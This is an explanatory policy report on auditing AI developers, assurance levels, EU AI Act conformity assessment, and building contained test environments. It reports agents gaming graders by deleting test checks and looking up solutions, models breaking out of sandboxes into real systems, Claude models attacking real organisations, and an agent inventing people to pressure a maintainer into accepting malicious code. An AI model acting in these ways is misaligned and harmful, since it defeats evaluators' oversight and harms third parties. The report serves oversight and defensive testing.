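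For a government deciding how to protect small companies, Kimi's one complete attack matters more than its rank. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and anyone who has downloaded the model can keep trying.

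## Auditing a system and its developer

After running its 300 benchmark questions, the benefits office still doesn't know whether the vendor had permission to train the model on claimants' letters, why the engineers chose their settings, who at the company can switch off a filter, or what staff did the last time a customer reported a serious error. An auditor looks for answers by reviewing data records, design documents, release logs and tests of the safeguards, and by interviewing the people who do the work. The answers also help the office judge future versions of the system. If the vendor's staff routinely skip their own checks, a good score on the current version is weak evidence that next month's update will work well.

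*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or a company. The paper's proposal covers only companies that develop closed frontier models, but most of the procedure also works for a benefits tool.

### The steps of an audit

The agency and the auditor should agree on the criteria before anyone collects evidence. Criteria can come from a law, a contract, industry practice or the developer's own safety policy, and each should specify what would count as failing it. For example, "The vendor tests every update on scanned files before release" is a much better criterion than "The vendor manages updates responsibly", because a single update without a test record fails the first, while the second doesn't specify what failure would be.

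The scope sets out which versions, teams and months the auditor will examine. To choose it, the auditor needs a list of everything relevant that the vendor runs, including internal tools and versions customised for one client. The contract also has to let the auditor expand the scope. If an interview reveals that a second team releases emergency fixes without review, and the contract covers only the first team, the auditor can't investigate the main problem.

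The audit criteria should determine what an auditor can access. For example, she needs the release log to check compliance with the rule about updates, because questioning the model isn't enough.

The auditor should pick the sample of evidence, because a vendor will probably pick good examples. A larger sample is also more likely to reveal skipped tests. If the vendor released 40 updates in a year and skipped the test for four of them, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 30% chance of missing all four, and one who checks 20 has a 5% chance. In interviews, it helps to ask staff to go through the last update step by step instead of asking what the policy is. The auditor can then compare their account with the log.

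The next step is to test the developer's claims against the evidence, which can mean rerunning some of its tests or checking its reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about the risks of automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used its model. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. None of these objections required access to the model. Anthropic's report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

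Each finding should state the criterion, the evidence, how widespread the problem is and how sure the auditor is. "We found no untested updates" means little unless the reader knows that the auditor checked 20 of 40 updates. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, as in other fields. The benefits office should treat a missing release log as a finding in itself.

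The developer then gets a chance to reply and explain its decisions. The auditor should keep the draft and record each change made at the developer's request, with the reason. If the two sides still disagree, the reply can appear next to the findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending the full report to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everyone else.

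Every serious finding needs a named person responsible for it, a deadline and a description of the evidence that would close it. A promise to "strengthen the update process" should not be enough to close a finding. The auditor should return, draw a fresh sample of updates and check whether staff tested them.

### Access and the claims it can support

An auditor can have years of internal records and no use of the model, or the reverse. The table therefore treats the main kinds of access separately, although people often describe access as a series of levels, each including the ones below.

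| Access | Claims it can support | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The system does or fails to do something in specified tests | Abilities behind refusals, causes of errors, whether other users get the same version |
| Versions without safeguards | What an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, and how much the safeguards reduce the risk | Abilities that the testers failed to draw out, and how staff run the safeguards day to day |
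| Internals | How retraining changes the model, whether it may be underperforming on purpose, whether it matches the deployed version | Why staff made their decisions, and what other models the company has |
| Documents and interviews | Where data came from, whether staff followed the release procedure, who accepted a risk | How the system behaves, and anything missing from the records |

An auditor who sees only a system's answers can prove a fault more easily than rule one out. For instance, an auditor could send the benefits tool pairs of claim files that differ only in the claimant's name and neighbourhood. If the tool asks one group for more documents, the auditor has found a problem without seeing any code. If it doesn't, bias may still appear in other kinds of files. Adan and colleagues argue more generally that even evaluators who control every detail of a test's design can't rigorously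 check many safety properties through answers alone.

An auditor with access to a version of the model without safeguards can run the same requests with the filters on and off. If the model helps with 60 of 100 dangerous requests with the filters off and 3 with them on, the filters prevent most of the dangerous help, and the auditor should check carefully who can disable them.

A model's internals include its weights and its activity as it produces an answer. Auditors with access to them can retrain the model to see whether an ability that seems to be missing comes back easily. They can also build a statistical signature of the model and compare it with that of the model that customers use. But most questions about a benefits tool concern its data and how staff use the tool. The vendor may also not have the internals if it rents its model from a frontier developer.

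Developers worry, with some reason, about leaks. Brundage and colleagues borrow an arrangement used in company mergers, in which a "clean team" reads the confidential material in an isolated environment and stays out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. In an audit, two people might read the training records on the developer's premises and give the rest of the team only their conclusions. This protects secrets, but their colleagues have to trust those two people.

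### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much of it relies on the company's own claims. Financial auditors have long faced an "expectations gap" because the public tends to think an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise less. To avoid the same confusion, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, whether it is good or bad for the company.

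| Level | Duration | What auditors can catch | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
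| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors query several versions of one system, can turn some safeguards off, and read a limited set of internal documents. They accept most of the company's statements without verifying them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They reproduce a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff in several departments, and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use.

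AAL-3 auditors have full access to all models and may examine any part of the company, and someone other than the company pays them. AAL-4 adds inspections of the computer hardware, unannounced visits and several independent teams. The paper suggests this level for agreements like one between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

Brundage and colleagues rate the best audits of the time at AAL-1, the lowest level on this scale. Their survey of practice up to December 2025 found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and few examined how a company was run. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report under review, which argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was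 "very low but not negligible".

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 with some investment, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. It describes the cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of its authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, so they have an interest in demand for audits. The levels still help a government specify what it is buying and report accurately what an audit has shown. For example, three weeks of queries would not justify telling parliament that concealment has been ruled out.

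### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 METR tried to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from using the models in the research. If AI is speeding up its own development, dangerous abilities could arrive before the defences against them.

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR's list of data for the assessment, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes figures on the main stages of training, the computing power behind each, benchmark scores for unreleased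 models and forecasts for a future one. The team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so the whole assessment depends on records and interviews.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

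The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. The published numbers alone are compatible with a fairly small acceleration. METR's confidence in a figure near 2 comes partly from evidence it could not publish.

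METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration is much weaker, because Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher who can write an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the computers to run it.

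Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it aimed to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers know roughly what is missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

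Anthropic's reason is plausible, since describing what makes training faster would help its competitors. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and no independent party decided whether each redaction was justified. A government could improve on this by having a vetted official read the full version and state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the material.

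An auditor's most valuable result may come from comparing the public and private versions of a developer's report. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, which an auditor could not have shown from the public version alone.

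Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

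The assessment doesn't fit neatly on the AAL scale. It lasted nearly three months and drew on company-wide records and interviews, as an AAL-2 audit would, but METR didn't test the unreleased models and couldn't verify how Anthropic used its computing power. On 15 October, two weeks before the work ended, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team the employee-like access that Anthropic had promised evaluators in September. Anthropic argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It concluded that evaluators should therefore see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

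Governments can use some of this expertise directly. METR provides technical assistance to the EU's AI Office and works with the UK institute. In this case, though, Anthropic extended the invitation and could decline individual requests.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, in which the provider shows, before sale, that its system meets the Act's requirements. The provider can usually carry out the assessment itself. Article 43, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), specifies who does the assessment.

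For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, benefits and law enforcement, the provider assesses its own compliance without a notified body. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation and confirms that its design process matches that documentation. For example, the vendor of a police tool that estimates the danger to a victim of domestic violence can approve the tool without outside review.

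Biometrics is the exception. A provider of a high-risk biometric system may assess its own system only if it has fully applied either the Commission's common specifications or harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, and the assessors also check it against the AI Act's requirements.

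A notified body gets better evidence than most auditors of frontier models. It examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can see the training and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own where appropriate. It can ask for access to the model only after other reasonable ways of checking conformity have failed. Certificates for Annex III systems last up to four years, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

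This arrangement depends on standards and assessors that are not ready. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects that authorities will have to designate the notified bodies, and those bodies will have to assess AI medical devices, all in less than two years. It thinks the work is unlikely to finish in time, and warns of bottlenecks and differences between countries. Late standards also complicate each assessment, because the assessor has to work out what compliance means for each product. Team-NB's members would do this work, so they have a reason to ask for more time, but they also know how many assessors they have.

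When standards are late, a biometrics company with none to follow loses the option of checking itself, which adds to the queue at the notified bodies. A company that sells hiring software may still check itself, but it has to interpret the Act's general requirements on its own. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification under commercial pressure. Hiring software doesn't endanger lives the way an aircraft does, but a vendor with a sales deadline has a similar motive to interpret an unclear rule in its own favor.

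Much of the checking therefore falls to public authorities. A national market surveillance authority can demand a provider's documentation and data. It can also demand source code, if the code is necessary to assess compliance and the authority has exhausted the other checks or found them insufficient. These powers are useful only to an authority with staff who can interpret the material. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended Act simplifies documentation duties for smaller vendors, so these vendors may have less documentation to provide.

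A public buyer should check a system before signing rather than wait for the market surveillance authority to do so. It can ask for the documents behind the provider's declaration and pay an outside body to check the most important claims. These checks are especially important for older systems, because a system that a public authority already uses may not have to comply until August 2030.

### Signs of a weak audit

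Narrow scope is hard to spot because every statement in the audit report may be true. A company can protect its public service well but leave the files containing its model's weights exposed, and a thief could then run the model without safeguards. An auditor who tested only the public service would miss this larger risk. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an abstraction error. One sign of it is a mismatch between the conclusion and the method, such as a report that calls a company's practices sound but describes tests of only one product. Another is a report that doesn't list what the audit excluded.

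An audit can also go out of date while the product keeps the same name, because the vendor can alter the system's behavior by changing the model's instructions, relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool. Readers should be suspicious of a report that names a model but omits its version number, settings, test dates or the changes that would invalidate the findings. METR's review of Anthropic's August report identified the models by date, so readers could see that the models were nearly four months old when it appeared. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing a company's governance once or twice a year and its major releases as they happen, while using software to monitor for faster changes.

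Sometimes the company under audit has chosen the criteria, which readers can check by tracing each criterion to its source. If every criterion comes from the company's own policies, and none specifies a number or an observable event that would count as failure, the company has in effect set its own test. METR, for example, considered a threshold for dramatic acceleration from Anthropic's own policy. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has now crossed that threshold, but METR's formal review says only that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. METR also estimated the rate of progress, which readers can compare with a threshold of their own, so the assessment depends less on Anthropic's definition.

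Audit findings that had no consequences are easiest to recognise when the same problem reappears in a second audit. In a first audit, the sign is a list of recommendations with no owners, deadlines or retests. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and found in November that the August report had understated the acceleration. These are different faults, so they don't show that Anthropic ignored the first review, but a government in METR's position would want a written account of what the company changed between the two. METR can do little more than publish its criticism. A notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the provider doesn't fix a problem by a deadline. An agency that commissions its own audit has no certificate to withdraw, but its contract with the vendor can make the next payment depend on passing the retest.

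## Building a test environment and keeping it contained

An audit may reveal that a vendor never tested its benefits tool on badly scanned letters, but it won't show how the tool handles them or how a caseworker with forty files waiting uses its advice. Testers have to run the tool under those conditions and observe both. Depending on the system, the test environment could be a locked-down computer, an imitation of a company's network, a set of streets with no residents or a mock airport checkpoint.

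### Facilities that already exist

The cheapest kind of test environment is a software sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer where a program can run without reaching anything else. (Regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise trials of new products, are different.) Inspect, the free testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can run models in sandboxes, and NIST notes that one type of sandbox lets testers specify which internet domains a model may reach. Any public authority can use Inspect, but the authority's staff or a contractor must configure the sandbox correctly.

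A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI agents can practise attacks. AISI runs its own ranges and tests frontier models on them, often with the models' safeguards turned off. Other public bodies benefit mostly from the results, which help them judge what an attacker with a current model could do.

The University of Michigan runs Mcity, a vehicle proving ground with real intersections and traffic signals, where testers can add simulated traffic around a real car. The University of Iowa's National Advanced Driving Simulator puts a human driver in a moving cab. A road safety agency could use the track to see whether a car brakes for a dummy pedestrian, and the simulator to see whether a distracted driver takes back control in time.

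Some systems must be tested on large numbers of people. The US Department of Homeland Security has used the Maryland Test Facility, which the contractor SAIC operates, to test biometric systems on paid volunteers. Vendors installed their equipment at a mock checkpoint, and staff recorded how quickly and accurately it processed the people who walked through. Such tests can show a border agency how well a camera works when people look away or misread the sign, which testing on a database of clear photographs would not.

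The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities are networks of laboratories and real-world sites in four fields: manufacturing, health care, food and farming, and cities. Consortia of universities, research institutes and other partners run them, with funding from the EU and member states. The Berlin university hospital Charité leads the health network, which gives developers access to clinical expertise and realistic hospital settings. The facilities mainly serve companies developing products, so a public buyer may need to involve the vendor. Their initial five years of funding began in 2023, so an authority planning tests for 2028 should ask what will replace that funding.

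None of these quite fits the benefits office, which would probably need a sandbox with invented claim files and a room where a dozen paid caseworkers could use the tool.

### Building an environment step by step

The work starts with a list of the conditions that might change the result. For a simulated network, these include the attacker's skill and starting point, how long the attacker can keep trying, and who is watching. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the AI Security Institute wants the prompts to reflect that inexperience and suggests taking them from recorded sessions with such users. The benefits office would list bad scans, missing pages and how many minutes a caseworker has for each file.

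No test environment can reproduce everything, so its builders have to choose what to simplify. They should record whether each simplification is likely to raise or lower the score. The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, has no active defenders, and Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, points out that the model also starts inside the network. Both simplifications make the attack easier. The limit on computing makes it harder, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview might have done better with more computing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Because these effects work in opposite directions, the score could overstate or understate what the model could do to a real company.

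Designers should divide a long task into steps they can score, so that a model that never finishes still produces useful data. They also need a way to restore everything to its starting state after each run. AISI's *Incident Report*, on a test in July 2026, describes an agent that left accounts and files on a public website, where later agents working on the same challenge found and used them. The later runs were therefore not independent, so any margin of error that assumes independence is unreliable.

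Besides the logs that any benchmark needs, the environment should record every command and network connection. These records need to be where the system under test can't alter them. Otherwise a tester may get a surprising score and have no way to explain it.

People who know the real setting should check the environment before anyone runs a scored test. This matters most when the real task, such as causing large-scale harm, is too dangerous to test and the testers use a safer stand-in. The AI Security Institute works with experts in the field to gather evidence that a stand-in is appropriate. The benefits office could mix its invented claim files with redacted real ones and ask experienced caseworkers to pick out the fakes. If they can do it easily, their reasons will show the builders what to fix.

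The builders then have to test the environment itself. A person should complete the task by the intended route, and a dummy agent that does nothing should score zero. Someone who did not build the environment should also try to reach the internet from inside it. In several of AISI's July runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI is now adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable as intended.

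The last step is to repeat the runs, because an agent that makes one different choice early on may end up somewhere else entirely.

### Results from the UK's simulated networks

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, in tests AISI published in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. According to Bowley, its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was not far behind in its best run.

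AISI also has a range, Cooling Tower, that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. No model had completed it when AISI tested GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that Mythos has since completed it, according to an update of 13 May. The figure of three successes in ten attempts comes from a less reliable source, TokenFeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design*. The table gives the number of attempts in which each model completed the whole attack.

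| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | No result |

Ten attempts are too few to compare models closely. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. Testers would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%, which is expensive when a single attempt can use 100 million tokens. The first success on Cooling Tower is more informative than the difference between three and six successes, because it shows that a model can complete an attack that none had completed before.

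The results apply to poorly protected companies. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the range as deliberately vulnerable. According to Infosecurity Magazine, AISI concluded from the April test that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained network access. Including human defenders in every run would be expensive, but testers could install the alarms without a team to answer them and count how many the model sets off. This would at least identify the attacks that work only if nobody notices them.

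Ranges, like benchmarks, become saturated as models improve. TokenFeed reports that AISI plans to build harder ranges, and the July test that went wrong compared an existing range with a new one.

### High scores from faulty tasks

A model can also get a high score because the environment has a flaw. This is more of a problem with agents, because a model that can write and run code has many more ways to reach an answer than one that only replies to questions. CAISI searched the records of its past agent tests for examples and found several, which NIST published in late 2025.

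Solution contamination occurs when an agent gets information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles from past competitions, is vulnerable to this because competitors have posted their solutions online. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 got the answer to a Cybench task from the internet, and one in which the older model o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix old bugs in real software, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software in which the bug was already fixed, which a programmer facing a new bug could not do.

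Other examples involved grader gaming, in which an agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the job. In CVE-Bench, an agent has to use a specified software flaw to affect a server, such as by making it stop responding. GPT-4o overloaded the server instead, and the scoring program counted this as a success. On five of 498 SWE-bench tasks, o4-mini passed by removing checks from the code or writing special rules for the test cases, so the fault would have remained in real use.

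Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. Five false passes in 498 tasks raise a score by one percentage point, which will rarely change a decision. But the CVE-Bench results covered only 15 tasks, so one false pass adds nearly seven points. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. All 14 models in one CAISI comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench task, though none of the guesses worked. GPT-5 found answers online more often than o3 did, so testers should not expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

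A score can't show any of this, so somebody has to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that average pass rates alone can hide important differences. A large test produces thousands of transcripts, many very long, and checking a handful will probably miss a rare trick.

CAISI therefore had other AI models read the transcripts first. According to NIST, each reviewing model gets a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of what counts and what doesn't, and a category for anything else suspicious. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, then had people check the flagged passages and refine the rules. Several models reviewed each transcript, and their disagreements showed where a rule was unclear. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution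 to compare with the agent's actions. They can still miss cases, so CAISI's counts include only the cheating it detected.

In a later post, *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI called for shared tools and methods, particularly as agents work on longer tasks. An agency that commissions a test should ask how the tester reviewed the transcripts and, if secrecy allows, request a sample of them.

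Depending on the flaw, testers can delete files that give away the answer, restore the scoring files before marking, add checks that the agent doesn't know about, or write clearer rules. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt forbade looking up any further details of the vulnerability, although human researchers would normally download the software's source code and study it. The new prompt allows this but forbids searching for ready-made attacks, and it counts overloading the server as a failure. Testers then have to enforce the rules, or a model that ignores them will score higher than one that follows them.

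### Agents that reached real systems

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a hacking benchmark and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not given the models direct internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown software flaw. They were looking for the benchmark's solutions, which they had inferred Hugging Face might hold, so this was an extreme case of solution contamination.

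OpenAI's staff could have intervened earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but that on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The review found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out. They mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In one incident, a model published malicious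 software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

The three models involved behaved differently when they found signs that a target was real. The oldest continued its attack, the second convinced itself again that everything was simulated, and the newest stopped. Anthropic found the pattern mildly encouraging but cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Google's Gemini also got into three real companies during a test run by Irregular, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Irregular said that a fictional company in its tests had mistakenly shared a name with a real internet domain, and that some environments had unintended internet access. Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real, that it did no damage and that the behaviour was not a case of misalignment. The test took place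 in May, but Google confirmed the incident only in September. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse.

Government testers had a serious failure too. In late July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of the runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given all the agents internet access, so none of them had escaped.

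The unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five. Anthropic's much lower rate, six runs out of 141,006, is not directly comparable because Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, across many kinds of test, while AISI counted runs of one hard challenge with the internet open. Neither figure is an estimate of how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

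### Realism and containment

AISI left internet access open because human attackers have it and the agents needed to download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both choices made the test a better measure of what an attacker could achieve, but they also made an accident more dangerous.

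Realistic simulations also make real targets harder to recognise. Cyber ranges often contain convincing simulated companies, so a company that looks real is poor evidence that an agent has left the range. Anthropic made this worse by stating in its prompt that there was no internet access. Testers should tell the agent accurately what it can reach and which systems are off limits, which takes almost no effort. Anthropic thinks this might have prevented its incidents. AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering or limit their internet use, because such instructions had not seemed necessary.

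Instructions do not contain a model, and AISI's report concludes that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. AISI already had detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is adding them to its cyber ranges. Its staff will now have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

CAISI had reached a similar compromise in late 2025, mainly to prevent cheating. According to NIST, its coding tests run fully offline, while its cyber tests allow agents to install software and visit approved domains. This is sensible, but the OpenAI incident shows that models can escape even when their access is tightly limited. OpenAI had restricted its models to installing software through an internal service, and they got out by using a flaw in that service. For the most capable models, it would be safer to load all approved software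 in advance and disconnect the environment completely.

Disconnecting the test environment from the internet makes it less realistic, but testers can recover some realism by adding copies of reference websites, a fake code-sharing site, and simulated people who answer messages. An agent could then try to deceive a simulated software maintainer instead of a real one. The simulated maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a human, so testers would have to report that part of the result cautiously, but using a simulation is still better than letting an unsupervised agent write to strangers.

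Tighter controls also slow the work. OpenAI accepted slower research while it repaired the flaws. An agency that commissions a test should allow for the delay in its schedule, or the tester will be under pressure to open a connection to save time.

### Preparing for an incident

Even a well-built test environment may fail. After the summer's incidents, NIST's institute published guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. NIST had also invited incident responders and critical infrastructure partners, as well as AI developers, to its workshop on managing AI incidents. Including them was sensible because the first organisation to notice an escaped agent may be its target.

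The 2026 incidents suggest that a tester's plan should give one person on each shift the authority to stop a run without asking permission, and a written rule about which alerts require it. OpenAI's on-call staff saw a warning and let the evaluation continue. AISI's staff terminated every run within an hour of their alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during the test.

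The plan should also specify who contacts the people affected, and how soon. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and notified Irregular and the organisations the following Monday. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have started repairs before they were notified. Testers should keep the logs, isolate the machines and search older runs for similar behaviour, as Anthropic and AISI both did.

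When a government hires an outside body, the contract should say which of them tests the environment's connections before the first run, and require the other to see the results. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test environment was connected to the internet, and either could have found out by checking. The contract should also say who watches the agents at night and who pays for repairs if the agents damage systems belonging to neither party.

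### The Commission's questions and the research exemption

The European Commission has treated the incidents as a matter for the AI Act. On 9 October it convened a special meeting of its expert panel to discuss them (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). By then, the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the requests cover external evaluation, the monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

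OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

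Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act product legislation and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

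The Commission says that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. On this view, the possible offence is failing to assess the risks of internal research. The Act's research exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But that phrase refers to deliberate trials outside a laboratory or simulation, and a developer can reply that it never intended one.

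The exemption seems weakest for models already on sale. OpenAI described only one of the models in the Hugging Face incident as pre-release, and named GPT-5.6 Sol separately. If customers could already use a model, the developer can't easily argue that all testing of it happened before it reached the market. The argument is much stronger for an internal prototype that the developer never planned to release, although that prototype may be the developer's most capable model.

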